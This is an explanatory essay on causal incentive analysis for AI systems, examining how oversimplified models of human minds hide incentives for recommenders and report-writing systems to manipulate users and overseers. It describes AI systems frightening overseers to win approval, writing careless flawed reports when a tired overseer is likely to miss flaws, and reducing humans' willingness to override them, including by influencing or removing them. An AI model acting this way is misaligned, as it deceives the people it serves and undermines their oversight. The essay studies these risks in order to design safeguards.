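# What AI incentive analysis misses when its model of the human mind is too simple

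## What does incentive analysis do, and what does it assume about people?

Incentive analysis is a way to find which parts of its surroundings an AI system could gain by influencing. An analyst draws a graph of causes and effects, marks the system's decision and the quantity its training rewards, and looks for paths from the decision to the reward. The method needs no access to the system's internal workings. It assumes the system is capable enough to find whatever raises its score, so an analyst can apply the method to a whole training set-up before the model is finished.

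Researchers call the graph a causal influence diagram. It descends from the influence diagrams that decision analysts developed to help people make good choices. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues instead used such diagrams to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method meant to stop systems from gaming their reward over many steps. The paper uses one of the criteria from *Agent Incentives* to show that an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control every later state of its environment, while the new method confines that incentive to the current step. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same diagrams to formalise the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.

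When the environment includes a person, the graph has to include a model of that person, and anything the model leaves out will also be missing from the analyst's conclusions.

### A recommender and its user

The standard example is a content recommender, an algorithm that chooses a series of posts to show a user and is trained with a reward for clicks. The designers want it to fit the posts to the user's interests without using polarising posts to turn the user into someone who clicks more predictably.

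Everitt and colleagues draw this situation with five nodes. The user's original opinions shape a model of those opinions, and the algorithm uses that model to choose the posts. The posts may shift the user's opinions, so a separate node represents the "influenced" opinions. Both the posts and the influenced opinions affect the clicks.

The nodes come in three types. The choice of posts is the decision node. Clicks are the utility node, the quantity the algorithm is trained to maximise. Everything else is a structure node, an ordinary variable in the environment. An arrow into a structure or utility node means causal influence, while an arrow into the decision node means the algorithm has that information when it chooses. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point forwards, such as from posts to influenced opinions to clicks.

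The diagram shows only which variables may depend on which others. The full model, called a structural causal influence model, adds a function for every node except the decision. Each function computes its node's value from the nodes that point into it and from the node's own exogenous variable, a source of variation that the diagram does not explain. The decision gets its function only when the agent adopts a policy, a rule for choosing based on what it observes. An analyst can then compute the probability of every outcome, as well as what would happen if some variable took a different value. An optimal policy maximizes expected total utility.

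### When influence pays

Decision analysts had long asked which variables a decision-maker would gain from controlling if it could, and they call that gain the value of control. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, applied the question to an AI agent's incentives and gave a test for answering it from a causal influence diagram. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, pointed out that this approach is too broad, because a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. They proposed a narrower concept that requires the agent to be able to influence the variable as well as benefit from doing so. The 2021 version of this concept is called an instrumental control incentive, which is an incentive to influence a variable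 because doing so changes the agent's utility.

The definition runs through a thought experiment. Take an agent that follows an optimal policy in some situation it can observe. Now suppose that one variable, X, takes the value it would have had under a different decision, d, while everything else responds to the decision the agent really made. If expected utility changes, and some such d exists for every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols:

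$$E\big[U \mid o\big] \neq E\big[U(X := X_d) \mid o\big]$$

Both expectations assume that the agent follows an optimal policy. U is total utility, o is what the agent observes before deciding, and X_d is the value X would take under decision d, so the right-hand side is expected utility with X set to that value. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this more intuitively by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that acts through every other channel. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility.

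Suppose, using invented numbers, that an algorithm can show a user either a political post, which hardens the user's opinions, or an apolitical one, which leaves them moderate. A user with hardened opinions clicks on the political post 50% of the time. A moderate user clicks on the political post 30% of the time and the apolitical post 40% of the time. The best policy is therefore to show the political post, which gives 0.5 expected clicks. If the algorithm still showed the political post but the user had the moderate opinions that the apolitical post would have produced, expected clicks would fall to 0.3. Because this differs from 0.5, the algorithm has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

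In this case, the influence on opinions also determines the choice, since without it the algorithm would do best to show the apolitical post. The definition doesn't require the influence to determine the choice. If moderate users clicked on apolitical posts only 20% of the time, the algorithm would do best to show the political post regardless of its effect on opinions, and the inequality would still hold. An effect through X that reduces the agent's clicks also counts, because the inequality requires only that the two sides differ. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier concept of intention, from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, is more refined on this point because it picks out only the variables that determine what the best policy does, though they consider its definition insufficiently formal.

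The concept of an instrumental control incentive excludes side effects. If the posts polarised users but opinions did not affect clicks, there would be no instrumental control incentive on opinions, however large the effect. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds a separate concept, the impact incentive, which covers influence on a variable whether it serves the agent's utility or is only a side effect.

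### The path test

Checking the inequality directly requires all the functions and probabilities in the model, which analysts often lack. The main theorem uses only the diagram. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X (X may also be the utility node at the end).

Everitt and colleagues prove that this test is sound and complete. Soundness means that the test never wrongly clears a variable if the graph is right. If no such path exists, either the decision has no route to X or X has no route to utility. In the first case, X would have taken the same value under any other decision. In the second, changing X does not change utility. Either way, both sides of the inequality are equal.

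Completeness means that the test clears a variable whenever the graph alone is enough to rule out the incentive. To prove this, the proof constructs a model in which the incentive exists for any diagram with the required path. Every variable is 0 or 1, each one on the path copies the one before it, and all the others stay at 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X is instead given the value it would have had under decision 0, that 0 passes down the rest of the path and utility drops to 0. Since at least one model with this graph contains the incentive, the graph alone can't rule it out.

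Completeness shows only that when a diagram "admits" an incentive, some model with that structure has it. The model that describes the real system may not, because an arrow permits one variable to depend on another without guaranteeing that it does. For this reason, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) states that a diagram can establish the absence of an instrumental goal but never its presence. In practice, a path probably does mean an incentive of some size. Nearly all probability distributions on an ordinary causal graph show the dependences that the graph permits, and Everitt and colleagues thought in 2019 that this result could likely be adapted to incentives. But the incentive could be negligible, and the test doesn't measure its strength.

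The informative verdict is therefore the negative one, and it depends on the graph having every arrow it should have.

In the recommender diagram, only the influenced opinions and the clicks themselves lie on a path from posts to clicks. The original opinions do not, because the algorithm has no way to change them, although it would gain from doing so. Everitt and colleagues explain the incentive to influence opinions by suggesting that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir strong emotions could raise the click rate. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom Carey and colleagues quote, had similarly argued that reinforcement learning on social media changes users to make them more predictable. Everitt and colleagues' explanation depends on emotion, but the diagram has no node for it and can include it only under "opinions". The same test can guide a redesign,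 such as rewarding the clicks predicted from the user's original opinions, and *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops objectives of this kind.

The result of an incentive analysis can depend heavily on how the analyst draws the diagram, as a dispute over actor-critic systems showed. In such a system, a critic scores possible actions and an actor picks actions with high scores. *Discovering Agents* (2022) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned the reliability of incentive analysis in a private communication in 2019. One apparently reasonable diagram treats only the critic as an agent. In that diagram, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from decision to utility, so the test finds no incentive in a system that one would expect to pursue reward. *Discovering Agents* replies that the correct diagram has two agents,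 so the single-agent test does not apply, and that a coarser diagram of the whole system as one agent does show the incentive. The reply seems right, but it concedes that an analyst who stopped at the first diagram would have reached the wrong answer from a correct theorem. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) has since examined when a coarser diagram of this kind is a valid summary of the detailed one.

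### What the method assumes about people

The recommender diagram represents a person as functions and noise. The noise consists of exogenous variables, which represent everything the analyst has not modelled. A bad night's sleep, a quarrel at work, the user's mood and their trust in the platform all go into the noise terms for opinions or clicks, unless the analyst gives them their own nodes.

The formal model assumes that the exogenous variables representing that noise are independent of one another and that nothing in the model, including the agent's decision, affects them. These assumptions may be tolerable for last night's sleep over a short session, but both look doubtful for mood. A low mood could plausibly affect both a user's opinions and their clicking, so the noise in the two would not be independent. Posts can also change moods, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*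 (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that changes to recommender algorithms do so.

The analyst must also know the causal relationships, which data on behaviour cannot always reveal. Everitt and colleagues show two diagrams that give the same probability for every outcome under every policy. Only one has an arrow from X to utility, and only that one shows the incentive. They add that this difficulty is partly alleviated because causal relationships often follow from the designers' choices about an agent and its objective. That holds well for the machine's side of the diagram, where designers know that the reward counts clicks because they wrote it that way. But nobody designed the link between a user's opinions and a user's clicks, so there the analyst has to rely on psychology or guesswork. Carroll and colleagues note that even the choice of nodes is often ambiguous. The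 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues recommends repeating the analysis over several possible structures when the right one is uncertain. This takes little effort but covers only the structures that somebody has thought of.

The analysis is also restricted to one decision. A recommender makes thousands of choices, so the analyst must either treat the whole policy as a single decision or hold all the other decisions fixed. Everitt and colleagues describe the drawbacks of each. Treating the policy as one decision obscures which choice carries which incentive, and it works only when there is a single agent. Holding the other decisions fixed is often unrealistic, because other decision-makers adapt. The recommender diagram has no other decision-makers, since the user appears in it only as structure nodes and clicks. A user who suspects the feed of baiting them and starts to click less is responding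 strategically, which a fixed function from posts and opinions to clicks cannot represent. Causal relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in these diagrams. Everitt and colleagues concede this limit in general terms, and it seems likely to matter when the relationship is a person's habit.

The analysis also assumes a perfectly rational agent. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues called this assumption "almost always unrealistic" but defended it as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on a variable is practically meaningful only if no variable acts as a proxy for another. Otherwise, an incentive on one variable can lead to the same decisions as an incentive on a variable that has none. This is an obvious concern for mental states, since opinions, moods and attention tend to change together.

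The method rests on theorems and worked examples. Carey describes the 2024 thesis's approach as conceptual and theoretical, and the thesis includes no experiments on AI systems. The theorems are solid, but whether a five-node model of a user is good enough is an empirical question that proofs about graphs cannot answer.

### From incentive to manipulation

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses a person's judgement, usually covertly, so an incentive to influence someone's opinions is not by itself manipulation. Definitions differ on the details, and Carroll and colleagues sort them along four axes.

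- **Incentive:** the influence increases the reward, or reduces the loss, that the system receives in training. They suggest instrumental control incentives as a way to make this precise.
- **Intent:** in acting as it does, the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The point is to separate systematic pursuit from accident, with no claim about machine minds.
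- **Covertness:** the person is unaware, to some degree, of how the system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Someone who knows about the influence and assents to it has been persuaded, on this account, and someone who knows and does not assent has been coerced.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off. One proposal compares the outcome with what would have happened without the action, but people change anyway, often for the better, and the choice of baseline carries value judgements.

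The path test covers only the first axis. It gives the same result whether a user's opinion shifted because a post contained a good argument or because the post made them angry, since in both cases the chain runs from posts through opinions to clicks. Covertness and harm depend on how the influence reached the person and what it did to them, which a single node for opinions does not record.

An incentive is therefore not sufficient for manipulation. A system may never act on the incentive because it has too little data or training, lacks the capacity, or settles on a strategy that is good enough. It may also act on the incentive benignly. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a reinforcement learner that orders mathematics exercises to improve learning. This system has an incentive to change what students believe, and needs that incentive to be useful.

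A system can also behave manipulatively without an incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues note that a randomly initialised system could, with extremely low probability, behave in a maximally manipulative way. They give the more realistic example of a language model that learns manipulation from internet text and novels, which contain plenty of it, and reproduces it when given the right prompt. An analyst who looked only at the objective would miss that this behaviour came from the training data. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice, and they argue that changing a system's incentives could keep it from converging on such behaviour.

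## How can a valid diagram hide a route to manipulation?

A causal influence diagram can follow every rule of the method and still omit the part of a person that a system would gain by influencing. The path test cannot assess a variable that is missing from the diagram. Depending on how the analyst left that variable out, the test's results for the remaining variables may still be correct, or they may miss a real incentive.

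### The alarming report

The following example uses invented numbers. An AI system writes reports for an overseer, and its training rewards it whenever the overseer approves one. Approval depends on how good the overseer judges the report to be, written q, and on how alarmed the overseer feels after reading it, written m. Both range from 0 to 1, and the probability of approval is

$$P(\text{approval}) = 0.2 + 0.6q + 0.2m$$

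The system can write a plain report or an alarming one. The overseer notices that the alarming report is less well argued, but it also frightens them.

| Report | Judged quality (q) | Alarm (m) | Approval predicted without m | Approval with m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Alarming | 0.6 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

An analyst who leaves alarm out of the model expects the system to write plain reports, because their predicted approval rate is 0.68, compared with 0.56 for alarming ones. But the real overseer approves alarming reports at a rate of 0.76 and plain ones at 0.68, so a capable system will write alarming reports.

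The test for an instrumental control incentive on alarm keeps the alarming report, with its judged quality of 0.6, but sets alarm to 0, its value under the plain report. Approval falls from 0.76 to 0.56, so the system has this incentive. Carey and colleagues point out that this comparison matches the natural indirect effect, a quantity from the statistics of mediation. An analyst with the numbers can therefore also measure how much each route matters. Alarm adds 0.20 to the approval rate and the drop in judged quality takes away 0.12, which leaves the alarming report 0.08 ahead of the plain one.

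The full diagram has four nodes, with arrows from the report to judged quality and to alarm, and from each of those to approval. The path test correctly flags alarm on this diagram.

### A mediator absorbed into an arrow

Alarm is a mediator in this example, meaning a variable through which one thing affects another. An analyst can delete a mediator without distorting the rest of the graph by following a procedure called latent projection, which *On statistical and causal models associated with acyclic directed mixed graphs* (2025) traces back to Verma and Pearl in 1990. Richardson, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs*, define it with two rules for any pair of remaining nodes, v and w:

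- Draw an arrow from v to w if the original graph has a directed path from v to w on which every node in between is one of the deleted nodes.
- Draw a two-headed arrow between v and w if a deleted node is a common cause of both. More exactly, there must be a path between them that runs only through deleted nodes, has an arrowhead pointing into v and another into w, and never has two arrowheads meeting at a node in between.

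Deleting alarm from the example turns the chain from report to alarm to approval into a single arrow from report to approval, and leaves the route through judged quality unchanged. An analyst can delete several variables in any order and get the same final graph. Richardson and colleagues also show that the projected graph implies the same independences among the remaining variables as the original.

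The path test also gives the same results for the remaining nodes in the smaller diagram. *Projecting infinite time series graphs to finite marginal graphs using number theory* (2023) states the first rule as an equivalence, with an arrow appearing if and only if the original graph had a suitable path. Any directed path in the full diagram from the decision through judged quality to utility therefore still exists in the smaller one, with each stretch of deleted nodes replaced by one arrow. No new path appears, because every arrow in the smaller diagram stands for an arrow or a chain of arrows in the full one.

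The numbers also stay the same. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, show how to remove variables from a model's functions while preserving its predictions about interventions and about what would have happened otherwise. In a graph without loops, this means substituting one function into another. The approval probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6q for a plain report and 0.4 + 0.6q for an alarming one. The incentive to influence judged quality is the same in both models, because in each, approval would rise from 0.76 to 0.88 if the alarming report had the plain report's judged quality.

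This kind of omission makes no verdict false, but the smaller diagram has no node for alarm. Its direct arrow from report to approval now stands for every influence that bypasses judged quality, which could be alarm, flattery or an easy-to-find approve button. Bongers and colleagues describe the removed part as a "black box" with a unique output for every input. A modeller may want to ignore what is inside the box, but an analyst looking for manipulation needs to know. The direct arrow also attracts little suspicion, because almost any diagram of this kind needs some arrow from output to feedback. As Ward, Everitt and colleagues observe in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, a person has to see a system's behaviour before evaluating it.

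### An arrow left out

An analyst who treats alarm as background noise leaves out both the alarm node and the arrow to it from the report. The diagram then runs from report to judged quality to approval, with alarm included in the noise term for approval. This diagram isn't a latent projection of the full one, because a projection would have kept a direct arrow from report to approval. If the analyst instead draws a node for alarm but no arrow to it from the report, the path test wrongly returns "no incentive" for alarm.

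Past data may not expose the mistake. If the overseer has only read plain reports, alarm has always been 0, and the formula 0.2 + 0.6q fits the records perfectly. The formula fails only when the system writes an alarming report. The analyst expects such a report to win approval 56% of the time, but it actually does so 76% of the time. A system that learns by trial and error from the overseer's decisions could discover this before the analyst does.

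Adding an arrow to a diagram never destroys a directed path, so an extra arrow can only make the path test give a false warning. A missing arrow can only make it give a false clearance, which is usually worse for safety because it gives designers a reason to stop looking. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) proves a related result for root cause analysis, which tries to find the component that made a system fail. A graph with too few arrows can exclude the true cause, while one with too many can allow explanations that the true graph rules out.

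### Two states in one node

An analyst may also represent a person's state of mind too coarsely. Suppose a diagram has a single node for the overseer's "concern", which covers both an informed belief that a hazard is real and mere agitation. A well-evidenced report and a frightening one could raise concern by the same amount.

Statisticians and philosophers have studied this problem outside AI. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines give a hypothetical example in which researchers conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease. The researchers don't know that the total is made up of LDL, which causes the disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A diet that produces a medium total with high LDL and low HDL leaves a heart disease risk of 0.8, while one that produces the same total with low LDL and high HDL leaves a risk of 0.1. Medium total cholesterol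 therefore has no single effect on heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines warn that a randomised trial wouldn't reveal this, because nothing in the trial would indicate that its result depended on how the researchers had changed the total.

In a second version of the example, total cholesterol fully determines the risk of heart disease, so a medium total gives a risk of 0.3 whatever the mixture. The total's effect on another disease, which HDL alone causes, still depends on the mixture. The case of the alarming report is closer to this version. Suppose an analyst merges judged quality and alarm into one node for the overseer's "impression", with the value 0.6q + 0.2m. The alarming report scores 0.56, and so would an excellent plain report with a judged quality of about 0.93. The model correctly predicts 76% approval for both, but the node doesn't show whether the overseer read a good argument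 or was frightened.

The path test flags "impression" in both cases. The recommender diagram similarly merged states by putting emotion under "opinions". Ward and colleagues also merge states. They mention the user's mood, but the incentive they identify from the graph is on the user's preferences.

Merging variables can also cause false warnings. Tikka, Helske and Karvanen (2021), in *Clustering and Structural Robustness in Causal Diagrams*, note that an arbitrary merger may create paths that the original graph did not contain. Suppose that long reports make the overseer irritable but irritability has no effect on approval, while the overseer's political views affect approval but the report can't change them. Neither variable lies on a path from report to approval. If the analyst merges them into "state of mind", the new node lies on such a path, and the test flags it. This merger fails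 the conditions Tikka and colleagues set for a safe one. One condition is that any variable in the group that receives an arrow from outside must lead, within the group, to a variable that sends an arrow out, and irritability does not. They also cite a review that found that many causal diagrams in applied health research use one node for several variables.

A merger can even produce a loop, which a proper causal graph can't contain, so *Efficient and Practical Clustering of Variables in Causal Graphs* (2026) considers only mergers that avoid loops. Suppose an overseer's trust in the system affects how closely they read, and close reading affects what they believe. Merging trust and belief into "attitude" gives a diagram in which attitude affects reading and reading affects attitude. Causal influence diagrams don't allow loops either, so the analyst has to split the node again or drop an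 arrow, and dropping an arrow risks a false clearance. The paper represents a merged node as a list of its members' values, which keeps all the detail in the functions, but the graph still shows a single node, so the path test gives a single verdict.

### Noise terms with a common cause

Tiredness breaks the model's assumption of independent noise when it affects several judgements by the same person.

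Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an overseer is tired on half of all days. A tired overseer misses 50% of flawed reports and a rested one misses 10%, so the overseer misses 30% on average. The system submits a flawed report in the morning and learns whether the overseer caught the flaw. It then chooses whether to write a careful or careless report for the afternoon. A careful report earns it 0.4, while a careless one earns it 1 if the overseer misses the flaw and 0 otherwise.

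If the noise is independent, the morning's result doesn't help predict the afternoon's. A careless report would earn 0.3 on average, so the system should always write a careful one. But if tiredness lasts all day, a missed flaw in the morning raises the probability that the overseer is tired from one half to five sixths. The chance of missing the second flaw then rises to about 43%, which makes the careless report the better choice, so the system learns to be careless on days when the overseer has already missed a flaw.

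The path test still works here. The argument that it never wrongly rules out a control incentive applies to each setting of the noise separately, so the noise terms don't have to be independent. The system can't influence the overseer's tiredness, and the test correctly shows no control incentive on it. But tests for what a system would gain by observing a variable do go wrong. Carey and colleagues list one that uses d-separation, a graphical rule for deciding when one variable carries no information about another. If the diagram omits the shared cause, that test incorrectly classifies the morning's result as useless to the system.

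Even with a better diagram, an analyst who checks only for control incentives will miss the behaviour in this case, because the system exploits a weakness it did nothing to create. If the system could also lengthen the overseer's working day, it would influence tiredness, and leaving tiredness in the noise would omit an arrow from the diagram.

An analyst who deletes a mediator can introduce shared noise by accident. If alarm made the overseer both judge quality more leniently and approve more readily, latent projection would usually leave a two-headed arrow between judged quality and approval. Standard causal influence diagrams have no two-headed arrows, so an analyst who deletes alarm and draws only ordinary arrows assumes an independence that doesn't hold.

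### One person, one episode

Every diagram covers a limited set of people and a limited stretch of time, and leaving out a person has the same consequences as leaving out a state of mind. Suppose the alarming report also reaches a colleague, who urges the overseer to approve it. A diagram that includes only the overseer may still include the colleague's influence in a direct arrow from report to approval, and then the verdicts on the other nodes still hold. Without that arrow, the test can miss the incentive.

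Stopping the diagram too early also removes the later rewards. Suppose a flattering cover note looks unprofessional and lowers today's chance of approval by 0.05, but creates goodwill that raises the chance by 0.02 for each of the next ten reports. In a diagram of one report, the goodwill that remains afterwards has no path to utility, so the test does not flag it. Over all eleven reports, the note gains the system 0.15 expected approvals.

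*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies this dependence on time in a model of an AI adviser that can give up some immediate reward to build influence over a person's choices. Whether the adviser does so depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much it values the next round compared with the present one. Building influence is worthwhile for the adviser when this number is above a threshold. If building influence requires no sacrifice, the threshold is 0 and the adviser's time horizon doesn't matter. If the adviser gets no bonus for the person's approval, the threshold is 1, since it has no reason to build influence. In this model, a cap on influence doesn't remove the incentive if it leaves room for the adviser to build more.

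A one-episode diagram correctly shows a system's incentives when training adds up reward within a single episode. Designers can usually check this because they choose how training does it. It is a mistake to diagram only one afternoon's interaction when the system's reward depends on how often people come back over a month.

### Whose fault is it?

A defender of incentive analysis can reply that none of these cases refutes the method. The theorem holds only for a graph with no missing arrows, so an analyst who leaves out alarm has misapplied it. If the analyst adds alarm to the diagram, the test flags it. Published results also come with explicit conditions. Carey, for example, proves that a shutdown procedure protects a human overseer if the AI system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant.

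This defence is mathematically correct, and it shows how to repair a diagram once somebody has noticed what is missing. But it doesn't help the analyst notice the gap, because the test assumes the diagram is correct. Ward and colleagues list among their open problems how to infer causal models accurate enough for safeguards against preference manipulation.

Errors in the analyst's model of the overseer are also unlikely to be harmless on average. A system that learns from the real overseer earns more reward by exploiting behaviours that the overseer approves more often than the analyst's model predicts. Training therefore tends to push the system towards behaviours the analyst has failed to anticipate, at least where they offer an easy reward.

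Another reason not to blame the analyst is that even a careful one may not know which diagram to use. For the actor-critic systems that Christiano raised, *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* proves that the one-agent diagram is a faithful summary of the two-agent one, even though the path test gives different results for the two. An analyst could describe every component accurately and still apply the test at the wrong level of detail.

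A cautious analyst could instead draw every arrow that might exist. This would prevent the test from wrongly clearing any variable in the diagram, but it would also flag nearly every state of mind, because almost all of them can respond to a report and affect approval in some way. Designers would learn little about which ones to worry about.

### Flagging harmless influence

Even an accurate diagram produces warnings about influence that nobody would object to. Suppose that alarm had no effect on approval. The system would write the plain report, and it would have an incentive to influence judged quality, because approval would fall from 0.68 to 0.56 if the plain report had the alarming one's judged quality. This incentive makes the system write good reports.

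The names of the nodes also don't show which influences are acceptable. A report about a gas leak should alarm its reader. But judged quality can rise for bad reasons, and Ward and colleagues give the example of a person who rewards a credible-sounding summary that misses key points.

The definition can identify an incentive on alarm even when the system's best choice is to leave the overseer calm. If the weight on alarm were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the plain report would have a higher approval rate than the alarming one, 0.68 compared with 0.66. But if the plain report somehow caused as much alarm as the alarming one, its approval rate would rise to 0.78, so the incentive on alarm would remain.

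*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention in a way that is closer to what people usually mean by manipulation. Intention concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, whereas an instrumental control incentive concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. An analyst needs the full model, with its functions and numbers, to tell the two apart, because the paper shows that they share the same graphical criteria.

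Honest and manipulative behaviour can also serve the same incentive. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that a capable system that treats its goal as settled generally gains when humans become less likely to override it. The system could achieve this by complying, by becoming indispensable, by influencing the people who can override it or by removing them. Clark leaves open which of these a system would choose, since that depends on the drawbacks each would have for it. In a diagram with one node for the overseer's willingness to intervene, compliance and manipulation appear as the same path from the system's decision through that node to its utility.

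## Do safeguards built on an incomplete diagram still work?

If the path test flags an incentive to influence someone, designers can change the training reward so that influencing the person no longer increases it. They rely on the diagram both to find the incentive and to decide which parts of the person to protect, so a state of mind that the diagram leaves out gets no protection.

### Freezing the user's preferences

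Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Designers train a separate model of the user's preferences, then freeze it and use its predictions as the reward. The recommender still has a reason to choose posts the user would like, but it gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, because the frozen model doesn't change with them.

This safeguard works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. A model trained on long browsing sessions would also learn how earlier posts affect later clicks. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if a user saw it on its own.

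The diagram doesn't show whether designers have met this condition. *Discovering Agents* points out that if the model learned from past click data, a change in how people react to posts would change its predictions, and therefore which posts the recommender learns to show. The recommender would then adapt to its own influence on people, even though its diagram has no path from posts through opinions to reward. The paper concludes that analysts can trust the diagram only when the rule that sets each non-decision variable is independent of the other rules.

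Showing posts one at a time also doesn't exclude emotions that act immediately. A frightening headline can get a click from someone who has seen nothing else, and the frozen model would learn to predict that click. The recommender would then have no incentive to change the user's opinions but would still earn reward by frightening the user.

Optimizing for frozen preferences can also discourage people from changing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who likes conspiracy theories when the designers record his preferences. If Bob later loses interest, the system's best strategy is to revive that interest. Retraining may not help, because by then Bob may again say he wants conspiracy theories.

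The same objective can push people away from their original preferences. In another example from the paper, Derek wants to become a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there.

### Penalising changes in preferences

Designers can instead keep the real clicks in the reward and add a penalty for changing the user. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on past recommendations and choices to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences. They then compare those changes with "safe shifts", which they consider unlikely to be harmful.

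They use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that chose at random. The training objective adds up how well the chosen items suit all three sets of preferences:

$$\sum_t E\big[x_t^\top u_t + \nu_1\, x_t^\top u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big]$$

Here x_t is the item the user picks at time t, u_t is their current preferences, u_0 is their initial preferences, and u_t^rnd is their preferences under the random recommender. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two baselines count, and all three terms had equal weight in the experiments. The table shows the results for recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on simulated users.

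| Preferences used to judge the items | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under a random recommender | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total, as reported | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised recommender shifted users' preferences towards ones that made their choices more predictable. The items they ended up choosing had almost no value when judged by their original preferences. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised recommender's higher total is weaker evidence of benefit, because the recommender was trained to maximise that total.

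Those figures assume access to the simulated users' true preferences, which no real designer has. When Carroll and colleagues trained and evaluated the recommenders using only their learned model, the penalised one still scored higher. But the unpenalised one scored a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, so the evaluation missed much of the damage. They also acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that real users probably change in more complex ways.

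The penalty covers only preferences. The method allows for other internal states that affect behaviour but doesn't model them explicitly. A post that makes users anxious therefore incurs a penalty only if it also leads them to pick items that don't fit their baseline preferences well.

Ward and colleagues identify two further problems with such penalties. The system still has an incentive to influence preferences, because the path from posts through preferences to reward still exists. It also has an incentive to stop users from developing new interests, since those would move them away from the baseline. Carroll and colleagues likewise warn against a system that actively keeps preferences static.

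### Ignoring the paths through a person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, instead proposes objectives that count an action's effect on reward only along permitted causal paths. Ward and colleagues note that a penalised system tries not to influence the user's preferences, while a system with a path-specific objective doesn't try to influence them. The path-specific system has no reason to change the user's preferences or to prevent them from changing.

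Designers apply the method in four steps:

1. They divide the environment into delicate and robust parts. A delicate state is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate influence. Political beliefs are an example, because it may be unethical to rank them.
2. They choose a baseline for the delicate part. The most principled option is to ask how it would develop if the system followed some trusted policy. Designers can also use a rule for how the state normally changes, or simply hold it at its present value.
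3. They estimate the delicate state under that baseline. The estimate must not depend on the action they are scoring, or the incentive will return.
4. They score each action by the reward it would earn if the delicate part took its baseline value while the robust part responded to the action.

In symbols, the score of action a is

$$\text{score}(a) = E\big[U(a,\; Z := Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

where U is total reward, Z is the delicate state and Z_ā is the value it would have under the baseline action ā. The frozen preference model is a special case that holds the user's preferences at their initial value. Designers generally have to compute these scores in a simulation, because experiments cannot reveal most of the effects involved.

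*The Reasons that Agents Act* restates an earlier test that makes "trying" more precise. An agent intends to influence something if it would be content to switch to another policy if that influence were guaranteed anyway. The system that writes alarming reports meets this test because it would do better with the well-argued plain report if the overseer were going to be alarmed regardless.

### Two tests and the stability condition

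Farquhar and colleagues first tested their method in a small game. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can take the long way for a reward of 1, or push the person into a river and take the short path for a reward of 10.

A standard agent pushes the person and collects a reward of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and scores every action as though the person were still on the path. The short path then appears blocked, so the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1. If a random error makes the agent push the person in, it takes the short path afterwards, because it responds to the person's current position.

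The other test used an existing simulation of recommenders, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on an article become more loyal to the platform and visit more often. Users also become more interested in the topics they see. The designers declared preferences delicate and loyalty robust.

All three baselines slowed preference drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and the trusted-policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. But none of them stopped it. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one causes more because it keeps showing people the same topics.

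The method therefore removes the incentive but leaves the side effects. It makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut under random fumbling.

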